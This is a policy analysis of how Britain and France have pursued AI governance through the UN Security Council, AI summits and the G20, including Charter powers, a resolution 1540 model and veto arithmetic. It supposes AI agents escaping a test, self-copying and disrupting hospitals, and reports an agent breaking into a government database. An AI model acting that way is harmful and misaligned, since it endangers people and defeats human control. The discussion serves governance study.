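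Neither country has often used its Council presidency to address AI. Britain presided in July 2023, November 2024 and February 2026, but held a formal meeting on AI only in July 2023. France presided in April 2025 and held only the informal Arria-formula meeting with Greece and South Korea. It held its first formal meeting on AI in September 2026.

### Britain and the Bletchley summit

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, gave the first British statement on AI in July 2023. According to the UN Security Council's record, he said AI could help both states and armed groups in a "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction", but could also help to stop them. He wanted AI to be open, responsible, secure and resilient. His definition of "secure" included, among other things, "safe and predictable by design", the part of his list closest to addressing loss of control.

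Cleverly, who presided over the Council's first meeting on AI, didn't ask it to act on any of this. He said Britain would bring world leaders together that autumn for the first major global summit on AI safety, where they would decide how to reduce the risks through coordinated action.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, invited China despite objections within his own party, and said a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Russia did not take part. Britain was arming Ukraine against Russia's invasion, so an invitation would have been surprising. Russia also had no frontier developer, so its attendance would have added little technical capability.

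Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, including four of the Security Council's five permanent members: Britain, China, France and the United States. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintended. The Council itself has never adopted a statement about catastrophic AI risk.

The declaration, which Britain had brought China in to support, created no obligations. On the second day, Britain left China out when a smaller group of governments met the leading companies and agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Excluding China made this agreement easier to reach, because companies would have hesitated to discuss their models' weaknesses in front of Chinese officials. But it also meant that the other governments could learn little about Chinese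 models from the testing.

Britain co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The promises were voluntary, but they covered what developers would do, which no Council text on AI has addressed.

### British statements after Bletchley

In December 2024 James Kariuki, a senior British diplomat, told the UN Security Council that the "United Kingdom-initiated AI Summit series" was among the signs of progress since 2023, according to the Council's record. He said Britain was writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the UN's request and had given £58 million for responsible AI research in six African countries. He acknowledged that AI could escalate conflicts, but did not raise loss of control.

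David Lammy, by then deputy prime minister, sounded more alarmed in September 2025. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, he said that everyone, including terrorists, now carried superhuman expertise in their smartphones, and that superintelligence was on the horizon. According to the United Nations' summary, he saw only one way forward, "resilience", meaning the ability to withstand attacks and accidents. A government can strengthen its own hospitals and power grid without anyone's permission, so resilience suits a country with little control over AI developers, although it does nothing to make those developers more careful.

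A year later, at France's meeting on loss of control, Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband put resilience third, after safety and transparency. He told members that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their first duty of protecting people, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On safety, he wanted rigorous testing of frontier models and a system of assurance around their development, so that others could trust the results. On transparency, he wanted governments to be able to see and assess the companies' work. He said the leading companies had already committed to this and governments should take up the offer.

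Miliband said the Council's founders had meant it for the greatest collective challenges, but he gave it no task in any of his three points. He looked to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for a single set of global principles and standards.

### France's broader agenda

France had different concerns. Its ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, told the Council in July 2023 that AI could protect peacekeepers and improve weather forecasts, but warned of cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and, "above all", information warfare. He cited disinformation campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic and around Russia's war in Ukraine. He called the UN an "irreplaceable framework" for dealing with AI, and said France was also working on rules within the European Union and the Council of Europe.

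In December 2024 Jay Dharmadhikari, de Rivière's deputy, warned that competing sets of rules could divide the world into rival models of governance. He told members that France would host a summit in Paris two months later to work towards a common framework. The summit's subjects would include AI's environmental impact and the concentration of the market in a few companies. He also said it would be a chance to find concrete solutions to AI-assisted disinformation and cyberattacks, which he described as threats to international peace and security. He suggested that the Council itself look at the use of AI in peacekeeping and in monitoring sanctions.

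The summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. That April a French diplomat reported the results to the Arria-formula meeting. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said that more than 100 countries had taken part, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. France had launched Current AI, a partnership for building AI capacity that aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. In a pledge on military AI, 27 states had promised never to give life-and-death decisions to machines operating beyond human control.

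At the same meeting, Russia called the Paris summit a closed event to which most developing countries were not invited, and said half the participating states had declined to sign its final declaration. The claim about signatures is only a little exaggerated, since about 60 governments and organisations signed. The charge of exclusion is harder to defend, because India co-chaired the summit and more than 100 countries attended. It applies much better to the Bletchley summit, which involved 28 countries.

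### The split over the Paris declaration

The main Paris text, a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, covered access for poorer countries, open and trustworthy systems, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. China and France signed it, but Britain, the United States and Russia did not.

The British government said that it agreed with much of the declaration, but it refused to sign, saying that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with harder questions about national security. The American government opposed the whole direction of international rules on AI, and Vice President J.D. Vance had come to Paris to warn against excessive regulation.

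Britain's stated reasons for not signing fit its earlier positions. Cleverly had warned the Council about weapons of mass destruction, and the Bletchley summit had concentrated on the most capable models. Days after Paris, Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government denied following Washington, where Donald Trump had taken office three weeks earlier. But it could have signed the declaration and published its reservations, as governments often do when they find a text incomplete, so a wish to avoid opposing the United States may well have played a part.

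Four permanent members signed the narrower text at Bletchley, and only two signed the broader one in Paris. The American government changed between the summits, and the Trump administration might have refused the Bletchley text too, so the comparison doesn't establish that the great powers find a text on catastrophic risk easier to accept than one on fairness and the environment. It does show that a summit signature can go out of date quickly, because American support for the series ended after an election.

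The names of the summits changed in a similar way, from "safety" in Britain to "action" in France and "impact" in New Delhi in February 2026. At the Arria-formula meeting in April 2025, a South Korean diplomat welcomed the change, saying that fears of an AI apocalypse had often dominated earlier discussions and that continued dialogue had led to a more balanced view. The summits had been moving away from loss of control for more than a year when the break-ins of summer 2026 made it urgent again.

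### France's turn to frontier risk

France moved back faster than its earlier speeches would have suggested. In late August 2026 Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, called for a "discipline of AI" in a speech to French business owners. According to KultureGeek's *La France reconnaît que l'Europe "a pris du retard" sur l'IA*, he proposed four steps:

1. Evaluate models before deploying them.
2. Monitor them afterwards.
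3. Notify others of incidents.
4. Share information between states.

He said this would prevent the most serious dangers without holding back innovation. The following month, a French diplomatic source said governments needed to discuss "the existential threat" that AI could pose to humanity, AFP reported in Boursorama's *IA*. France had not used such language in the Council in 2023 or 2024.

France continued to raise older concerns. Orain's *Kontrola galdu aurretik AA arautzeko beharraz ohartarazi dute NBE gobernuek* (2026) reported that at the September meeting the French presidency also raised investment bubbles, damage to jobs and equality, and AI's use of water and energy. That month, Emmanuel Macron spoke to the General Assembly about autonomous weapons and called for a common international framework so that algorithms would not obscure human responsibility for the use of force, according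 to La Nación's *La IA, un poder que exige un marco común*.

Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age to argue for common rules, but other French leaders have used the same comparison to argue for national strength. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said AI was a revolution on the scale of atomic energy and that France had to succeed in it as it had in the past, Sada El-Balad reported. He listed €655 million in extra investment and an AI assistant for all civil servants. In October, Macron's office announced a special defence council on AI and called the technology a strategic field "like space or nuclear energy", according to Report's *Macron to convene Defense and National Security Council meeting on AI* (2026).

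These aims are compatible, since France can want both rules for everyone and a stronger industry of its own. Barrot said in August that Europe had fallen behind but could still catch up, and that it was not condemned to let "a few foreign monopolies, Chinese or American" take the profits. American and Chinese officials therefore have a reason to suspect French proposals, because a pause or a strict testing rule would hold back the leading companies most and give the others time to catch up.

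Yvette Cooper, Miliband's predecessor as British foreign secretary, warned of an AI "Hiroshima" in an essay that called for global rules, according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. She thought Britain was well placed to bring countries together, partly because of Bletchley. She also said Britain should expect less from the United States, which she saw withdrawing from its old role as a global referee. A country like Britain may be able to fill some of that role, but the United States would still have to accept any agreement on frontier AI.

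### Where the two now differ

By late 2026 Britain and France wanted similar things from AI companies, namely testing, incident reporting and some way for outsiders to check the results. They differed more over how to get them.

France wants common rules for advanced AI and mechanisms to ensure compliance with them. Sada El-Balad reported that Barrot called for both after a video meeting on controlling the technology, organised by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. France belongs to the European Union, whose AI Act already puts legal duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. France can therefore ask others to accept obligations that resemble its own.

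Britain has no equivalent law. It intends to seek international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this order, since a British law would reach American developers only through what they sell or do in Britain, and companies would find it harder to avoid rules that several large markets share. But if other governments also wait for an agreement before legislating, there will be no binding rules until they reach one. Britain would also be asking for commitments that it hasn't yet written into its own law.

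The difference shows in how each country treats Washington. Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI, Hürriyet Daily News reported, at the same Council meeting where the United States rejected one. Miliband stressed that Britain's institute works "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading companies. Britain needs that cooperation to see American models before their release, which limits how hard it can push for binding rules.

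### From the G7 at Évian to Britain's G20

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the summit at Évian in June. The diplomatic source quoted by Boursorama said France would use both this presidency and its Council presidency to defend multilateralism. China and Russia do not belong to the G7, so a G7 agreement could cover the American companies but would leave out the Chinese ones. In their reported remarks to the Council that September, neither Barrot nor Miliband drew on any AI commitment from Évian.

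All five permanent members belong to the G20, along with India, Brazil, South Africa, the European Union and the African Union. On 22 September 2026, the day before France's Council meeting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that he would put AI at the heart of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He wanted to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026).

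Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" with close ties to the United States, an improving relationship with the EU and decent relations with China and India, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. He did not list Russia, and in the same speech he accused Russian agencies of spreading disinformation in Britain and trying to interfere in its 2019 election, which Russia denies. But Russia is also a G20 member and would have a say in any text the whole group adopts.

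Relations with China may also be less comfortable than Burnham suggested. Britain's cybersecurity agency has warned the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years and said China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to Smout and Piper's Reuters article *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*.

The MP Victoria Collins asked whether the G20 plan would cover the security of AI models, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the protection of infrastructure. In a written answer for the Foreign Office on 27 November, Chris Elmore promised cooperation on a broad range of opportunities and risks, and said full details would come after the G20's summit in Miami.

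Three days later Burnham said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The four briefers had asked the Council for much of this in September. Politico, as relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, describes four principles of oversight in the plan and several obstacles to it: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

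Enikos also calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which would be quite different from a G20 agreement. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can hold up a text, whereas a coalition can go ahead without unwilling countries. Britain could probably gather a respectable number of signatures that way, but if the United States or China stayed out, the result would resemble that of the Paris summit.

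### What the two tracks have produced

| Gathering | Permanent members present | Text | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, July 2023 (Britain) | All five | None | Later Council meetings on AI |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | All but Russia | Declaration signed by 28 countries and the EU, including all four present | Scientific report on AI risks; voluntary testing of models |
| Paris, February 2025 | Britain, China, France, United States | Declaration with about 60 signatories, including China and France; 27 states' declaration on weapons | Current AI partnership |
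| Arria-formula meeting, April 2025 (France and others) | All five | None, as the format allows none | No formal action |
| Council, September 2026 (France) | All five | None known | None known in the Council |
| G20, 2027 (Britain) | All five are members | Manchester Compact proposed | Still to come |

The summits produced more than the Council did, though the Council had better attendance. Bletchley has the best record of the six, mainly because Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report there. Yoshua Bengio led the work, with contributions from researchers in many countries. A report like this gives governments a common account of the evidence, which they need before they can agree on what to restrain, though it doesn't itself restrain companies.

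The Paris declaration on weapons shows that an agreement among chosen partners can leave out the states with the most advanced AI. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute told the Arria-formula meeting that the 27 states that joined came from Europe, Africa and Latin America. The group therefore did not include the United States or China.

### Do summits help the Council or weaken it?

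Supporters of the summits can argue that they help prepare the Council's work. When Bengio briefed members in September 2025, he drew on the report begun at the Bletchley summit. Denmark used the Arria-formula meeting to invite more states to join the Paris declaration on weapons, and Greece mentioned that its prime minister had endorsed it. Eight months after that meeting, Denmark, Greece and France were three of the four governments behind the joint statement on AI in which Council members promised to stay engaged with the subject. Working together in Paris may have made this cooperation easier.

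The opposite reading is that summits weaken the Council's role. British and French speakers have repeatedly warned the Council of a serious danger and then named another forum to deal with it: Bletchley in 2023, Paris in 2024 and the G20 in 2026. Ministers have limited time, and a government that expects to sign something at its own summit has less reason to spend months negotiating a text with Russia. Other members may also conclude that Britain and France expect little from the Council if they don't bring their proposals to it.

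Because of this, the Council may have missed a chance to warn of catastrophic harm from AI between the Bletchley summit and Trump's return to office in January 2025. Britain, China, France and the United States had all signed such a warning. Russia could have blocked it in the Council, but it might also have let a mild text through, as it did with the presidential statement of October 2024. Britain held the presidency in November 2024 and is not known to have proposed such a text.

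Even so, the summits are probably not the main reason the Council has adopted so little. Russia objected to the Council's involvement at the first meeting, before any summit, and since 2025 the United States has opposed global governance of AI in any forum. Both countries would have held these positions without the Bletchley and Paris summits. The summits did produce evidence and some voluntary testing, and Council members have used some of that evidence.

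Britain will have a chance to connect the two tracks because its next Council presidency should fall in the first half of 2027, during its G20 year. It could, for instance, ask Council members to discuss the compact's proposals on incident reporting while the G20 is still negotiating them. Russia, which was not at Bletchley, would be present at both discussions.

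## What the Charter would allow the Council to do

The Security Council, unlike a summit, can impose duties on every UN member, and the UN Charter sets few limits on the kinds of danger the Council can act against.

Suppose a company's AI agents escape during a test, copy themselves onto servers in several countries and disrupt hospitals there, and the company can't stop them. The Council's possible responses would range from an investigation to the use of force.

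### From an investigation to the use of force

Any affected government could bring the case to the Council, which could investigate under Article 34 whether the situation was likely to endanger peace if it continued. The article covers any situation that "might lead to international friction", so nobody would have to prove that one state had attacked another. The OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government database would probably have met this test. Article 34 does not give investigators a right to enter a company's premises, so they would normally need the host government's permission.

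Before taking stronger measures, the Council would have to determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter doesn't define these terms. Security Council Report describes such determinations as political rather than strictly legal, so members have a lot of room to judge how serious a danger is. It also notes that the Charter is widely understood to be technology-neutral, because its main rules on peace and security refer to effects rather than particular weapons.

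A finding under Article 39 would also weaken an objection the United States would probably raise. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and a government could argue that its rules for its own AI companies are a domestic matter. But the same article makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

Article 40 might be the most useful in the first hours. It lets the Council call for provisional measures to stop a situation getting worse, without prejudice to anyone's rights. In the example, the Council could call on the developer's government to make the company shut down the agents it still controls and hand over its records, and on other governments to disconnect infected servers. The pause button that China's ambassador asked for in 2023 would be such a measure. The Council can meet at short notice, but agents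 can copy themselves in minutes, so companies and network operators would have to act first.

Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations, transport links and means of communication. The list is not exhaustive, and Security Council Report notes that its wording has been cited in support of measures against digital networks. For AI, the Council could tell all states to stop selling advanced chips to a developer, freeze its assets or cut a data centre off from the internet. Because sanctions put pressure on someone who can change course, they would suit a company that refused to stop training a dangerous model, but an asset freeze would do nothing about agents that nobody controls.

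If such measures would be inadequate, Article 42 allows the Council to act with air, sea or land forces. The Charter's drafters expected governments to put troops at the Council's disposal, but *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) calls that arrangement a dead letter. The Council authorises willing members to use force instead. Bombing a data centre could end a training run, but it would not remove copies of a model stored elsewhere. If the data centre were in the United States or China, bombing it would also mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

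Article 25 requires governments to comply with the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives this duty priority over their other treaty obligations. The duty falls on states, not companies. To change what OpenAI does, the Council would have to place an obligation on the United States, and American officials would then need authority under American law to enforce it.

Article 26 of the Charter also makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, with the help of the Military Staff Committee, which consists of the permanent members' chiefs of staff. The Council has never produced such a plan. The Cold War soon divided the permanent members, and governments negotiated arms control through treaties and other forums. Article 26 would suit frontier AI poorly, because a general-purpose model isn't an armament in the ordinary sense and the Council would only submit plans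 for UN members to consider.

### Can a privately built model be a threat to the peace?

Article 39 does not require a threat to the peace to come from a state. The Council has treated terrorism, weapons in private hands and a disease as such threats.

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which treated every act of international terrorism, not only those attacks, as a threat to peace. The resolution required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that earlier Chapter VII resolutions had dealt with particular situations or conduct, whereas this one covered a form of behaviour wherever it occurred. The Council took the same approach in 2004 with resolution 1540, on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and acted largely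 in anticipation of what terrorists might do.

The Ebola outbreak is a closer precedent for losing control of an AI system, because there was no enemy. In resolution 2177, adopted in September 2014, the Council found that the unprecedented extent of the outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. By then the disease had killed more than 2,000 people. The Council didn't invoke Chapter VII, and mostly urged governments to send help and lift travel restrictions.

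The Council could therefore find that a privately built model threatens peace, but no single precedent covers binding rules against loss of control adopted before a disaster. Resolution 1540 shows that the Council can act early and impose duties on all states. However, it concerned nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which hardly any government thinks private groups should have. The Council also acted on Ebola, a danger no one was to blame for, but it did so late and imposed no duties.

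Much would depend on what the Council called a threat. Calling "frontier AI" a threat would be far too broad, since millions of people use these models harmlessly. A finding about one group of runaway AI agents would be the easiest to defend, but by then the damage would have begun. The Council could act earlier against models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, because tests can produce some evidence of that ability before anyone uses it. A general finding that loss of control threatens peace would be the hardest to get, because members would have to accept a forecast, and the United States has dismissed such forecasts.

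### What resolution 1540 requires

Resolution 1540 is the best model for binding rules on AI, partly because it was a response to private suppliers. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes how manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly providing goods and knowledge for weapons of mass destruction before 2004. The treaties on these weapons had different members and rules, and they were aimed mainly at states.

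The resolution also began as a negotiation among the great powers. According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, the United States and Britain discussed early versions with each other, then brought in the other three permanent members. The five agreed on a text before the elected members received it. More than 30 other governments commented at an open meeting on 22 April 2004. The sponsors then revised the draft, and all fifteen Council members voted for it on 28 April.

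According to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, every state must:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery;
- adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, or from helping or financing others who do;
- keep account of sensitive items and protect them physically;
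- police its borders against trafficking in them;
- control exports, including transit, brokering and finance, and punish violations.

The Council asked for "appropriate effective" laws and measures but left the details to each government. It also said that nothing in the resolution would alter the existing weapons treaties or the work of their inspectors.

The resolution defines a non-state actor more broadly than its focus on terrorism suggests, covering any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority in the activity concerned. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst cite a company that transports chemical weapons without government authorisation. An ordinary business can therefore fall under the resolution even if it does not intend to help terrorists.

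### The committee and its record

A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors the resolution and works by consensus. States report to it on their laws and controls, and it records each state's measures in a table called a matrix. It also matches states that need help with those that offer it. A group of experts supports the committee and visits states on invitation. Comprehensive reviews of the system took place in 2009, 2016 and 2022, and the next is due in 2027 (1540 Committee, 2025).

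The committee has no power to punish anyone. Before the vote, Britain assured worried governments that any enforcement action would require a new Council decision. An early draft would have allowed states to stop ships carrying suspect cargo, but China and others had this provision removed. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst explain that if a government doesn't cooperate, the committee can only report it to the Council, which at least draws public attention. Pakistan said on the day of the vote that it would not accept inspections of its nuclear facilities, but still voted in favour.

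By November 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted a report, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025). The other eight were 21 years past the original deadline. This is a good record for reporting, but a report can describe plans as well as laws. Only 39 states had submitted a voluntary action plan. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, have passed national export control legislation. Resolution 1540 has required every state to have export controls since 2004, so the other five appear to be behind.

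Some governments lack the means to comply. In August 2025 the committee had 33 requests for assistance from 24 states, according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*. In March 2026 members hadn't yet appointed a chair for the committee, so the United States, as Council president, gave the annual briefing. There were also vacancies among the committee's experts. The committee's first technical guide to export controls came out only in 2025.

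This record shows that the Council can get nearly every government to acknowledge a duty and still wait decades for many of them to carry it out. Nobody knows what would have happened without the resolution, so the record can't establish whether it has kept weapons away from terrorists.

### The objection that the Council was making law for everyone

States normally make general rules by negotiating treaties, which they can refuse to join. In resolution 1540, the Security Council's fifteen members instead imposed permanent duties on all other states. India, which had no seat on the Council at the time, asked "who will monitor the monitors?" and warned that making rules this way could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly.

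The UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) records that some Council members shared the concern even as they voted for the text. Pakistan said the Council couldn't legislate for the world. It also pointed out that the Council couldn't enforce the disarmament obligations of its five nuclear-armed permanent members, because they had the veto. Algeria accepted the resolution only as an exception, until states could negotiate binding rules. Brazil saw no need to put the whole text under the Charter's enforcement chapter.

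Spain, one of the sponsors, said that the Council was legislating for the entire international community and welcomed the unanimous vote for that reason. The sponsors' main defence was that the matter was urgent, because no treaty properly covered terrorists who wanted these weapons and negotiating one could take years. They also said that each state would write its own laws. Britain stressed that the duties applied to the permanent members as much as to other states.

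Urgency is a strong argument when the danger is clear and the only thing missing is a treaty to address it. The claim about wide consultation is weaker. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst say the sponsors were unusually open, but note that the open meeting changed very little in the draft and that the real negotiations were held in private.

The objection would be stronger for AI. In 2004 nearly everyone agreed that terrorists shouldn't have nuclear weapons, and most states had already accepted treaty obligations on such weapons. Governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and many want more access to it. Britain's point about equal duties would also be weaker, because a rule on frontier models would affect a handful of countries far more than the rest. Most governments might find such a rule easier to accept for that reason, so long as it didn't make the technology harder for them to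 get.

### A resolution 1540 for frontier AI

A hypothetical draft could follow the 2004 text closely. Whether it would pass is a separate matter, since any permanent member could veto it.

| Clause in the draft | Model in resolution 1540 | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of frontier AI, and its use to make weapons of mass destruction, threaten international peace and security | Preamble | Well for weapons; the Council has made no such finding about loss of control |
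| States shall not support non-state actors that try to use AI to make such weapons | Paragraph 1 | Almost word for word; the existing duty already covers most of it |
| States shall prohibit companies from developing or releasing frontier models without adequate safeguards | Paragraph 2 | Partly; the 2004 text bans an activity outright, while this would ban doing it carelessly |
| States shall account for frontier models and large computing centres and secure them against theft | Paragraph 3(a) and (b) | Well for buildings and chips; poorly for models, which people can copy |
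| States shall control exports of frontier models and advanced chips | Paragraph 3(d) | Well in legal form; China and India already object to such controls |
| States shall notify one another of serious AI incidents | None | A new clause would be needed |
| A committee of the Council shall review national reports | Paragraph 4 | Well |
| Nothing here alters existing treaties or the work of other bodies | Paragraph 5 | Well; it could name the General Assembly's AI panel and dialogue |

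Definitions would be the hardest part. In 2004 the Council could rely on existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and for related materials it referred to existing treaties and national control lists. Members still argued over the terms. The final text covers missiles and other delivery systems only if they are "specially designed" for such weapons, and Pakistan asked who would judge that.

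The term "specially designed" would not work for frontier AI, since a general-purpose model isn't designed for any one use. The Council could instead define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This kind of threshold is easy to write into a rule, but the committee would have to revise it regularly because developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. "Adequate safeguards", "serious incident" and "loss of control" have no agreed definitions either. If each government supplied its own, a company could meet the standard in one country and violate it in another.

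The 2004 definition of "non-state actor" raises a different problem, because it assumes that a government can authorise an activity and that anyone without authorisation is outside the law. If a country requires no permission to train a frontier model, it isn't clear whether a developer there acts under lawful authority. The draft would have to name companies expressly or require states to license them, and Washington opposes licensing.

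Every state would report, but some reports would be much more useful than others. Most states have no frontier developers and would have little to say about them, but they could describe their controls on chips passing through their ports, the computing centres on their territory and the laboratories that make DNA to order. The United States and China would have the most to disclose, but would first have to get much of it from companies. The committee would include all fifteen Council members, so China and Russia would receive any American report on a dangerous capability. For that reason, the United States would probably describe its laws and leave out the capability.

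The committee could verify compliance with some of these duties much more easily than with others. Anyone can check whether a country has passed a law. Large computing centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use, though seeing a building doesn't reveal what a company is training inside it. To find out what a model can do, testers need access to it. Britain and the United States have institutes that get such access through voluntary agreements with the leading laboratories, and PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance. A committee like the 1540 Committee couldn't demand access on their behalf. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that no secret copy of a model exists.

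Without inspection powers, the draft would mostly show which governments had passed laws. A binding duty could still help, because it would give American or Chinese officials a reason to require safety tests from companies that now choose whether to cooperate. But the duty would be to take "appropriate effective" measures, and a reluctant government could easily avoid acting by saying that its companies' voluntary commitments already qualified.

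### Adapting existing tools

In *Aware but Unwired*, its September 2026 paper, the NYU Center on International Cooperation identifies five gaps in how the Council deals with AI:

1. Members have no structured access to technical expertise on AI-related risks.
2. The Council doesn't consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled risks.
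4. It has done little to work out what AI means for findings under Article 39.
5. It has fallen behind the wider UN in using AI for its own work, including mediation, peace operations and sanctions monitoring.

The Center argues for adapting the tools the Council already has, because a new subsidiary body or agenda item would need a consensus that the permanent members don't have. It suggests recurring briefings on AI, closer attention to AI in each country's file, and more use of expert groups to monitor violations that involve technology. It also suggests that the Council clarify how AI relates to Article 39. It expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist limits on it, and sees more promise in using AI to help the Council's peace work.

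This is realistic about politics, but the paper is mainly about AI in conflict, so some of its proposals, such as better mediation software, have little to do with catastrophic risks like a frontier model escaping. The gaps in expertise and on Article 39 matter much more. If members discussed beforehand what kind of AI emergency could threaten peace, they wouldn't have to start that argument while AI agents were spreading. They could do this in a closed meeting without adopting anything. Any understanding they reached wouldn't bind them later, but in an emergency each member would at least know what the other fourteen were likely to say.

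The Center also thinks that the Council's debates can help form customary international law, the unwritten rules that develop when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control" may make some positions harder to defend. Customary law forms slowly, though, and the United States now openly rejects global rules for AI.

Resolution 1540 already obliges governments to stop private groups from making biological weapons, with or without AI. Its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists, so a government that listed certain models could arguably bring them under the resolution without a new Council vote. UNODA reports that participants at a March 2026 forum in Manila, which Japan and the Philippines held partly to promote the resolution, worried about controlling technologies such as AI that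 cross borders in intangible form. Punzi's *New technologies and AI* (2024) examines what military AI could mean for the resolution.

The 2027 review would be a natural time to ask governments how they prevent people from using frontier models to make biological weapons. The committee, whose mandate runs until November 2032, could also follow its guide on export controls with a voluntary guide on testing and securing such models. All fifteen members would have to agree to the guide, but they wouldn't need to settle who should govern AI.

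## How five vetoes limit what can be adopted

The UN's founders meant the veto to block action, not discussion. In June 1945 the four sponsors of the Charter conference, Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States, explained that no single member could prevent the Council from considering a dispute. They kept the veto for later steps, beginning with a decision to investigate, because they thought an investigation could eventually lead to enforcement.

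### Blocking a meeting and blocking a text

A member that wants to stop a formal meeting usually objects to its agenda, which the Council has to adopt first. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 32 procedural votes, 19 of them on adopting an agenda. On 31 January 2022, Russia objected to the agenda to try to stop a meeting about its troops on Ukraine's border. Russia and China voted no, ten members voted yes, and the meeting went ahead.

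Even holding a meeting requires nine votes. In March 2024 Russia requested a meeting on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. No member voted against the agenda, but twelve abstained, so the meeting didn't take place. None of the 32 votes was about AI, although Russia objected to discussing AI in 2023 and 2024.

The five permanent members can't pass a resolution by themselves. A resolution needs nine votes, so at least four of the ten elected members must join them, and any seven of the ten can defeat it by abstaining. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen Council members. If the permanent members agreed privately on an AI text, they would still need support from elected members that had no part in writing it before the Council could adopt it.

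### The Shapley-Shubik power index

In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure a voter's power. If Council members come out in support of a draft one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose support turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's score is the share of all possible orderings of the members in which it is pivotal.

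An elected member is pivotal only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members. If it arrives earlier, there are too few votes. If it arrives later and all five permanent members are already there, the draft has already passed. If a permanent member is still missing, no elected member's arrival can make the draft pass. The number of orders that meet the condition comes from three steps:

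1. Choose which three of the other nine elected members arrive first. There are C(9,3) = 84 ways to do this.
2. Put the eight early members in any order, which gives 8! = 40,320 possibilities.
3. Put the six remaining elected members in any order, which gives 6! = 720.

Dividing by 15!, the number of ways to order all fifteen members (about 1.3 trillion), gives the score:

C(9,3) × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.0019

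Every order has exactly one pivotal member, so the fifteen scores add up to 1. The ten elected members score about 0.019 in total. The five permanent members split the other 0.981 equally, so each scores about 0.196, or 105 times as much as an elected member.

Wolfram's *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council* expresses the same rule as a weighted vote. Each permanent member has seven votes, each elected member has one, and a draft needs 39 to pass. If one permanent member withholds its votes, the other fourteen members have at most 38, so the draft fails.

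The ratio of 105 to 1 depends heavily on what one counts. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, compares it with two other indices, which give roughly 10 to 1 and 2.5 to 1. All three ratios follow from the Council's rule:

| Index | What it counts | Permanent member | Elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | Share of orders in which the member is pivotal | 0.196 | 0.0019 | 105 |
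| Banzhaf | Winning coalitions that would lose without the member | 848 | 84 | 10.1 |
| Deegan-Packel | Winning coalitions with no member to spare that include the member | 210 | 84 | 2.5 |

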